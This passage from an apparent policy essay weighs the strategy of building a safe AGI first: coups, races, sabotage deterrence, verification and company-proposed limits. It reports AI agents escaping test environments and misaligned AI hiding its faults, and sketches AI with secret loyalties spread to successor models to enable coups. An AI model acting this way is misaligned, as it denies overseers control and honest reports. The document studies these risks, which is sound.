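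How much power a lead gives depends on the weapon. A few surviving nuclear-armed submarines are enough to deter an attack, so a nuclear power is hard to dominate. Computer networks are easier to overwhelm because defenders have to fix many flaws, which Project Glasswing found takes months. A lead of a few months would therefore probably let the leader do enormous damage to a rival state, but not overrule a nuclear-armed government. A lead of several years during a fast takeoff might be enough to overrule one, if the leader was willing to take the risk.

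### Bargaining from strength

Aschenbrenner would rather the United States bargain with China than attack it. He calls an early treaty on safety "fanciful", because each side could too easily break it and race to superintelligence. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. As Amadori and colleagues quote the proposal, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology.

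The timing would be difficult because China's leaders would have to see that they had lost while they could still fight back. Otherwise there would be nothing to bargain over. They would also have to believe the United States' promise not to interfere, which it could break at will. The United States could make the promise more credible by giving China inspection rights or its own access to the system, but each concession would reduce the superiority that was supposed to make China accept.

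*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that treating superintelligence as a national security matter helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this worry some support, because a public plan to win first and negotiate afterwards would probably make rivals more afraid of losing.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI governance, thinks this gave the country at least the threat of a decisive advantage. Wu thinks the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was too small for that.

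Shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, quoted by Convergence Analysis, he suggested that the United States could insist on disarmament in every country that did not join it in a close military alliance and share its military secrets. If this took one or two wars, he wrote, they "would be brief". An international authority would eventually control all uranium and have the sole power to make bombs. The plan closely resembles the AI strategy because a country would use a temporary lead to make its monopoly permanent and then hand that monopoly to a wider body.

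Albert Einstein considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union and rejected it. He noted that no military leader had suggested the Soviet Union would surrender without a costly ground invasion of Europe and Asia. Even victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and the Americans policing the Soviet Union for generations. Einstein preferred a world government that the Soviet bloc could join later.

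The American nuclear monopoly also gave the United States less power than the word "monopoly" suggests. The country had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the large Soviet army in central Europe could have responded to an attack by advancing west. The monopoly did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. American intelligence analysts also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. In the summer of 1949, they thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

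Diplomacy failed too. The physicist Niels Bohr had interested President Roosevelt in approaching the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, but Winston Churchill opposed this and Roosevelt deferred to him. The American plan of 1946 would have let the United States keep its bombs until international controls were working, a condition the Soviet Union would not accept. Aschenbrenner's deal would require similar trust from China.

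The United States may have lacked the will to enforce its nuclear monopoly more than the power. The strategy requires both. If a government would not fight a terrible war to stop Stalin from getting the bomb, it might not fight one over a foreign data centre either.

Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons favour the strategy. AI can speed up AI research and improve defences, while a bomb cannot design a better bomb or shoot down an enemy's. An AI lead might therefore grow, unlike the American nuclear monopoly, which could only end.

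Other differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have one use, but AI could provide medicines and wealth, so many more people have a reason to build it. Making a bomb also takes scarce material and large plants, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. And unlike a bomb, an AI system might have aims of its own.

Aschenbrenner draws a different lesson from nuclear history. He credits the United States with using its strength to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, by offering help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. He calls this the only approach shown to work. The approach did slow the spread, but five countries had tested nuclear weapons by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested them since. Although the world has survived with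 nine nuclear powers, it might not survive if one of nine AGI projects lost control of its system.

### A company in command

The better a project solves alignment, the more the outcome depends on who oversees the system. Soares expected that people wise enough to align an AGI would hand over the large decisions, but someone else could end up giving the AGI its orders.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. If AI replaced these people, it could be loyal to a single leader, or have a secret loyalty that tests failed to reveal. And if only a few people had access to the best AI, they could use it to plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone trying to stop them.

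The head of a company has no army and little legal authority over outsiders, so the most worrying route to power is AI that is secretly loyal to that person. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. The chief executive tells this AI to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation does the same to its successors. Nobody else in the company needs to know. Eventually the armed forces buy some of these secretly loyal systems.

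Alternatively, the company could hack into existing military robots, or use its AI to develop weapons without employing anyone who might report it. It might not need many robots or weapons. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. Forethought also estimates that one developer could run an AI workforce equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030.

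All of this depends on much better AI than exists today, and the secret-loyalty route also needs armed forces that have handed much of their work to machines. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models with hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain condition is met, but passing a laboratory test is much easier than passing military inspection and then winning a coup. For now, employees can check the power of a company's head by refusing to cooperate, resigning or talking to reporters, and staff at the leading companies have recently done the last two. Automating their jobs would gradually remove that check.

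### A state in command

A company also controls its system only as long as its government allows. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directing federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order ruled out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

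Ten days later, the government told Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the order in a letter, and calls the order unprecedented. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

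In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company understood that somebody had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company announcement reproduced by Willison (2026), and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

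OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. At the government's request, it instead began on 26 June with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June.

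The government took over the decision to release the models, but Anthropic kept the weights, and the directive did not stop its American staff from using them. The government overruled the company within hours, with a single letter based on existing export-control powers. A company that planned to use its AGI to restrain other developers could not count on being allowed to do so, and an order that locked out its foreign staff could also interrupt its safety work.

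The government has also resisted limits on its own use of AI. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) traces another dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September, an appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

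An elected government has a far better claim than a company to decide how to use a system this powerful. It also has an army, police and tax records, so a leader who wanted to stay in power would face fewer obstacles. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the armed forces rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance for when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders.

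Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, because a robotic army would never mutiny and surveillance would catch every dissident. He thinks almost anyone would find it hard to resist using such power, but hopes the American constitution would hold. Amadori and colleagues are less confident and warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the superintelligence overthrows the existing political and military authorities. That person could be an engineer or a foreign hacker who had inserted a back door.

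### A coalition in command

Several governments could share command so that none of them could use the system alone. Suppose a single leader has a 10% chance of wanting to abuse it and a 90% chance of approving a legitimate use in time. If five governments with the same odds decide independently by majority vote, the chance of approving an abuse falls to about 0.9%, and the chance of approving a legitimate use in time rises to about 99%. Requiring unanimity makes abuse almost impossible, but it lowers the chance of approving a legitimate use in time to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A majority vote looks much better than unanimity on these invented figures.

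The members would not really be independent. They might be allies with the same enemies, or take advice from the same AI. Their votes would also mean little if one member hosted the data centres and could run the system without the others. The Commerce Department's directive shows how quickly a host country can deny foreigners access. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the American framework, which the government had not published, allowed developers to share their models with other governments.

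*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. If the system needed hardware in several of them, each could withhold its share. But the project would be slower and have more places to guard, and an enemy could paralyse it by disabling one country's hardware. Aschenbrenner also wants an alliance of democracies to lead, but expects the United States to be in charge of the alliance.

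### From stopping rival AI to stopping opponents

To stop every rival AI, a system has to be able to find people who are hiding, get into their computers, and overcome them if they resist, and these abilities also work on people who don't develop AI.

| Ability | Use against a rival AI project | Use against political opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Find a hidden data centre | Find organizers and journalists' sources |
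| Hacking | Shut down a training run | Shut down a newspaper or a party's computers |
| Persuasion | Win support for a ban | Spread propaganda |
| Robots and drones | Seize a data centre | Break up a protest |

A government's opponents would be easier targets than a foreign AI project, because they have fewer resources and usually live within the government's reach. Once people relied on AI for most of their work, a government could weaken its opponents just by restricting their access to it. Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. Under the current system, this could happen in secret.

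Whoever commands the system would also have to define "dangerous AI". An opposition group that used its own AI to expose government surveillance would interfere with the guardian's work. The guardian could then treat that AI as a threat, just as Goertzel's Nanny would treat a device for switching the Nanny off.

### Checks on whoever holds it

Some of the proposed checks are built into the AI. Forethought wants developers to train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups, bypass security or insert secret loyalties into other systems. Independent groups would test whether the AI followed these rules, and auditors would examine the models, their training data and the code for hidden loyalties. Security would have to stop a developer's own executives from obtaining a version without these rules.

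These rules would conflict with some forms of the strategy. An AI that refused to bypass security could not sabotage a foreign laboratory, so the project would have to make an exception, and anyone planning a coup would try to use that exception. The AI could find software flaws for the owners to fix, or help treaty inspectors, without an exception. These milder forms of the strategy are therefore easier to protect from abuse than a pivotal act.

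Other checks are legal and political. Conner suggests that Congress could give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and that no one person command enough of it to stage a coup. But courts and legislatures work slowly, and a project with a lead of a few months might finish using its system before a judge heard the first case.

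The most direct check on a coup is to avoid having a single leading project. Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is much higher with one project than with several, and advises governments not to centralize development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. This advice conflicts with merging the American companies to gain time for safety work. After a merger, nobody else in the United States would have comparable AI to resist the people in charge.

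Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, would accept the competition. Naam, whose family left a dictatorship in Egypt, considers concentrated power the greatest risk and wants many developers to use their AI systems to check one another. He says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. He therefore disagrees with the strategy's supporters mostly about its first premise, that one careless project could kill everyone. If that premise is true, leaving many projects free to continue is extremely dangerous, but if it is false, concentrating power to stop them could easily do more harm than it prevents.

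Wide access does not remove the danger of coups either. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* argues that as AI with strong hacking abilities spreads, a smaller group can disrupt a country at a critical moment. Several well-guarded developers who can inspect one another's systems would probably be safer than either a monopoly or unrestricted access. But competition would give each developer reasons to cut its safety work short.

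A leader trying to seize power could try to remove any of these checks. Forethought replies that no leader could remove all of them alone, and that some leaders would never consider a coup unless they saw a clear opportunity. Most of the checks therefore have to be in place before AI is capable enough to help with a coup. A project racing a rival would be tempted to delay them, because audits, shared access and outside approval all use up some of its lead.

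## How rivals would respond: racing, sabotage or agreement

When a project spends part of its lead on safety or oversight, its rivals have more time to act. They could race harder, try to sabotage the project, or offer to stop if it stops too. Their choice depends largely on what they expect the project to do with its AGI.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

If the leading project promised to use its AGI only to stop dangerous AI, a rival government would have reason to doubt the promise. The same abilities would also work against a country's power grid and air defences, so the rival could learn little about the project's intentions from what the system can do. Once the system was running, nobody could punish the project for breaking its promise, and even if its current leaders were sincere, their successors might be less so. A rival that believed the promise would still have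 to worry about an accident.

Some supporters of an American lead have made such promises even harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that Amodei wrote of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese and Russian planners can read this too. Critch expected this kind of fear to cause much of its harm before anyone had an AGI to use.

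### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman don't try to settle how powerful superintelligence would be. They take the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence and argue that the same assumptions make the race self-defeating. There are two:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. States are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival.

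The case for racing depends on superintelligence improving armies rapidly and on China understanding what it could do. If the improvement were only gradual, other states could keep up by building their own superintelligence. Without that understanding, China would have no reason to race.

But a China that did understand would see an American project as a threat to its survival, above all because the system might disable its nuclear weapons. It might attack American data centres or chip factories with hackers or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. It would have to attack before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three cases:

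- **Its rivals have not noticed the danger.** But then they aren't racing, so the United States has no need to race either.
- **It hides the project.** This is unlikely to work, because rivals can watch construction, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- **Its rivals think they might win.** Then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

The project loses its lead if rivals can steal its work, but they have more reason to attack if they can't. Moving everything to one guarded site would make theft harder, but it would also give an attacker a single target.

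Even if the United States avoids war, it still has to control the system it builds. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a system would gain such a military advantage only if it improved extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. The faster a system improves, the less time its makers have to develop ways to control it.

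Even if the AGI stayed under human control, a country that raced to build it to protect liberal democracy could lose liberal democracy at home to the few people commanding the system, especially if it worked in secret and in a hurry.

The argument works well against a national race, but it doesn't fully cover the strategy of building a safe AGI first. A government that races is worried about a rival state, so it doesn't need to race if that state is ignoring AGI. A careful project might still have good reason to build first even if foreign governments were ignoring AGI, because it is worried about careless developers anywhere, including in its own country. Those governments would probably start paying attention once the project's AGI began shutting down projects abroad.

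#### A trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. Their example has these payoffs for a state:

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **The state builds** | 2 | 1 |

(The paper's table seems to have the 0 and the 2 swapped, but its text makes the intended order clear.) Building is the better choice here only if the rival builds too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would be better whatever the rival did.

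Suppose the state thinks the rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and building is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even inspectors who were far from perfect could give a state that much confidence.

This result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to building alone. If a government valued building alone at 9, it would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back before it did the same. If it valued building alone at 11, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and it would build even if it trusted its rival completely. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or dictatorship. A president who thought alignment was easy would choose a higher number.

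Another of their examples shows how trust could change a government's decision. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as the catastrophe. It would therefore build, but if inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5%, it would hold back.

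### Would a rival really go to war?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country that starts a race could lose it, start a war, or lose control of its AI. They worry most about losing control, because it could end in human extinction.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if it became obvious that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

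A race could also cause a war that nobody planned. Analysts can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A country that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly automated retaliation. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

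Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and companies associated with the United States. Many of these are in the technology industry, which benefits from fear of China. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. But if Americans keep talking about a race, China may decide it has to join one.

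Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* supports part of this picture. Xi Jinping has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, but Chinese developers put less emphasis on AGI, and China treats AI more as a means to other ends. This offers some reassurance about China's intentions in 2025 and 2026, but it is weaker evidence about what China would do if it saw an American company close to superintelligence.

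Premise 1 could still be true if China lacked interest, because the danger could come from elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few such projects could afford to compete at the frontier, but better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

Rendall and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to give alignment methods away, since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon. Sharing alignment methods would weaken premise 1 by lowering the risk from each later project, and it would not require a treaty. However, it would help only with developers willing to use the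 methods, and some of the methods might also make AI more capable.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance. They call the standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that has kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. A state that sees a rival racing to superintelligence expects to suffer whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it, so it will try to disable the project. Because every state knows this, none dares to make a serious attempt at dominance.

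A rival state would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as an insider tampering with training data or hackers making chips fail. Training runs are unpredictable enough that the victim might blame bad luck. If sabotage failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power supply, then bomb the centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think defenders could not stop all sabotage. No current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction. A Manhattan Project for superintelligence in the American desert would be visible to satellites, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

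The standoff can stay peaceful only if each side knows what would provoke an attack and how far the other would go. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, improving cyberattacks so that nobody needs to use bombs, and letting inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. AI might one day do these inspections and report only whether a site complied with the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but hope that the threat of sabotage will push states towards verification.

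#### Detection, thresholds and escalation

A state can deter a project only if it notices the project in time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that this is easiest while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, and it may not always need that many. For deterrence to work, security at AI projects would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to monitor and sabotage the projects. Few companies could achieve that balance, and a careful project would not want to leave itself open to sabotage.

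Choosing the threshold for an attack is just as difficult. Even METR was unsure whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. A government that set a low threshold would have to attack ordinary commercial projects, while one that set a high threshold might act too late. MIRI's *Summary* adds that countries which had given up trying to dominate one another could still build dangerous AI to make money.

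Sabotage can also fail or escalate. Iran went on enriching uranium after the Stuxnet cyberattack. A government whose data centre burned down might retaliate against the wrong country. A danger particular to AI is that tampering with a model's training to weaken it could damage its alignment instead. The careful project might then launch a system that passed its tests but was no longer safe.

Despite these faults, the threat is a serious obstacle to the strategy because it applies to careful projects as well as careless ones, and a rival that can't tell them apart has no reason to spare the careful ones.

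### When a strike pays

A simple calculation shows what a leading project could do about this. A rival gains by striking if

chance the strike works × chance the leader would otherwise dominate × loss from domination > cost of the strike.

Suppose the strike has a 50% chance of working, the leader has a 60% chance of dominating if nobody stops it, and the rival puts its loss from domination at 100. Striking reduces the rival's expected loss by 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30. If the rival expects 20 in harm from striking, mostly because a strike might start a war, the rival strikes. The leader can change this calculation in several ways.

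| What the leader does | Chance the strike works | Chance of domination | Loss | Value of the strike | Does the rival strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| Accepts believable limits on its power | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 15 | No |
| Shares the benefits of its AGI | 0.5 | 0.6 | 60 | 18 | No |
| Protects its data centres | 0.3 | 0.6 | 100 | 18 | No |

Protection is the riskiest of these because it takes years. A rival that sees construction under way knows that an attack will soon be less likely to succeed, so it has a reason to strike at once. Sharing benefits works only if the rival expects the leader to keep sharing after it has won. The offer would be more convincing if the rival received something it could keep, such as its own copy of a useful but limited system.

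Reassurance about domination may not be enough to prevent a strike. Suppose the leader has cut the chance of domination to 30%, but the rival also sees a 20% chance that the leader will lose control of its system, which would be just as bad. The strike is then worth 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.2) × 100 = 25 to the rival, which makes striking the better choice again. The leader therefore has to show both that its intentions are good and that its system is aligned.

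Quiet sabotage is harder to prevent than an open strike. If hackers have only a 20% chance of stopping the project but the rival loses just 5 by trying, the attempt is worth 12 to the rival at the start and still worth 6 after the leader has halved the chance of domination. A leading project should expect such attempts even from rivals it has largely reassured.

A rival's response also depends on how far behind it is. A rival that is close behind may prefer to race, because it could win. One that is far behind can't win and faces a leader that is more likely to dominate, so sabotage looks better. A longer lead therefore gives a project more time for safety work but also gives rivals more reason to sabotage it.

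### Whether an agreement could replace the strategy

If governments could agree to stop all dangerous AI projects, nobody would need an AGI to do it. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, compared this possibility with three others:

- **Off switch and halt.** Countries build the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous AI development everywhere, then probably use them.
- **US national project.** The American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide.
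- **Light touch.** Governments leave most decisions to companies.
- **Threat of sabotage.** Countries keep AI weak by threatening one another's projects.

They rated how much of each major risk every scenario carries.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
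| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship. The ratings are judgements by people who already favoured a halt, and someone more hopeful about alignment would give the national project a lower risk of losing control.

The strategy mostly resembles the "national project" scenario, or the "light touch" scenario if a company carries it out. MIRI thinks that even an American victory would be unstable, because power would soon pass to the AI systems. That follows if nobody can align those systems, but a defender of the strategy assumes that somebody can.

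The most attractive part of the proposal is that it separates the off switch from the halt. Governments could start tracking chips and agreeing on emergency procedures without first agreeing that a halt is necessary. Someone who worried only about terrorism might support the same measures. Putting them in place could take years, so governments that waited for a disaster would probably be too late.

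Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt is not a complete strategy. They think it might have to last for decades while researchers learn how to build advanced AI safely. Somebody would still have to build the first superintelligence afterward, but they would not have to finish their safety work in the few months before a rival caught up.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a slower route to superintelligence, called Plan A, rather than a long halt. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent runaway self-improvement, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo explained its four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026):

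1. Buy time by letting AI research advance at a steady pace.
2. Make AI research completely transparent, while keeping customers' conversations private.
3. Spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries catch up with the frontier.
4. Keep the progress reversible, so that countries that break the deal can't race faster than they could have before it.

Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it did. AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, when it outperformed top human experts. Development would then pause at that level while people and AI worked on alignment, and the pause would continue if they couldn't solve it. The economy would still roughly double every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have jobs.

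The third principle is the opposite of the strategy's second premise, which requires a careful project to be ahead. Plan A deliberately gives up the lead so that no company or president controls the only powerful AI. This would reduce the danger of a coup and give China a reason to sign. But if the deal collapsed, the world would have several equally capable developers and much more computing power. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, well-matched competitors take the greatest risks.

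The fourth principle is supposed to deal with this by having countries destroy the data centres they had built since the deal began. They seem unlikely to do so, because each would be destroying its most valuable equipment just as it started to fear the others. The principle would work better if inspectors from several countries controlled a way to disable the chips.

The project's members put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks the plan would still carry roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe. On these figures, the chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe is about 4% to 17%. It is low mainly because adoption is unlikely, which governments could change by deciding to adopt the plan.

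### How hard alignment is

Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke compared cooperative development, the pursuit of a strategic advantage, and a global moratorium in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024). They found that the best choice depends on how difficult alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives.

As noted earlier, the case for building a safe AGI first depends on how much extra time alignment takes. If it takes a few weeks, almost every developer can manage it, and governments can require it. If it takes a few months, a careful project with a good lead can finish the work, while a careless one would not bother. Building a safe AGI first makes the most sense in this case. If alignment takes many years, no plausible lead is long enough, and only an agreement to wait would help.

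The strategy therefore suits a fairly narrow middle range. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, partly because a misaligned AI could hide its faults and developers may have to stop and redo their work several times. He is not sure a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, although a billion fast, aligned AI researchers might finish in a few years. A more optimistic researcher could put alignment in the middle range, but nobody can currently show that it belongs there.

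### Whether an agreement would hold

Hendrycks and colleagues call a voluntary moratorium implausible because armies want AI that can hack and act on its own, and these are among the abilities that would trigger a pause. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and some states would break the treaty unless it was backed by the threat of force.

Katzke and Futerman take a more general explanation for why arms control is rare from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that they learn how to win a war. That balance is easiest to achieve when the weapon looks different from civilian technology and the rest of the economy doesn't depend on the weapon. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres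 and nobody would yet be using its product.

That argument is less convincing than it was in 2024, because the companies closest to AGI now sell their best models to the public, and the same training run can produce both a commercial product and a step towards superintelligence. However, the AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first inspection devices would cost less than $10 billion, and later ones would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If these estimates are roughly right, money is not the main obstacle to inspections.

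Better algorithms are a more serious problem. If they became six times as efficient every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 13 in five years. MIRI therefore wants to restrict the publication of algorithms that would let people build superintelligence with much less computing power. Plan A calls for publishing nearly all AI research, which would make cheating easier to detect among declared projects but would also give a secret project the best methods. The AI Futures Project replies that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. That argument is much weaker during a long pause, when the open projects wouldn't be advancing.

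Washington or Beijing might reject even an agreement that could be verified. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would appeal to China because it offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as an attempt to keep China behind. The two governments could therefore disagree about who should be ahead even if both feared losing control of AI.

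Friedman's objection is hard to answer while American leaders think they can win safely. It would be weaker if they came to believe that their own companies could not control the AI they were building, since a lead in uncontrollable AI is worth very little. In terms of the trust dilemma, the government would then put a lower value on building alone.

### Limits proposed by the companies

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present the limits as a way to keep people in control while AI keeps improving. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had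 adequate safeguards before passing each one.

OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. In September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

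Anthropic replied on 4 December in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, because such training can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

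Amodei published his own proposal a few hours before OpenAI's. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop later ones.

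Six weeks is a real sacrifice when a competitor can catch up in eight days, but two weeks is very little time to check a system for hidden aims. Neither measure binds anyone else. OpenAI is still trying to build an automated AI researcher, which *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed among the company's main goals in September.

Even if every American company accepted shared limits, a first system held below them might not be able to restrain a foreign system built without them. The companies would then need governments to extend the limits to other countries, and the companies' leaders disagree about how. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Altman favours an international forum led by the United States.

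### What the two governments have said

President Trump has described AI as a contest with one winner. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He softened his tone in November, saying he didn't mind guardrails provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

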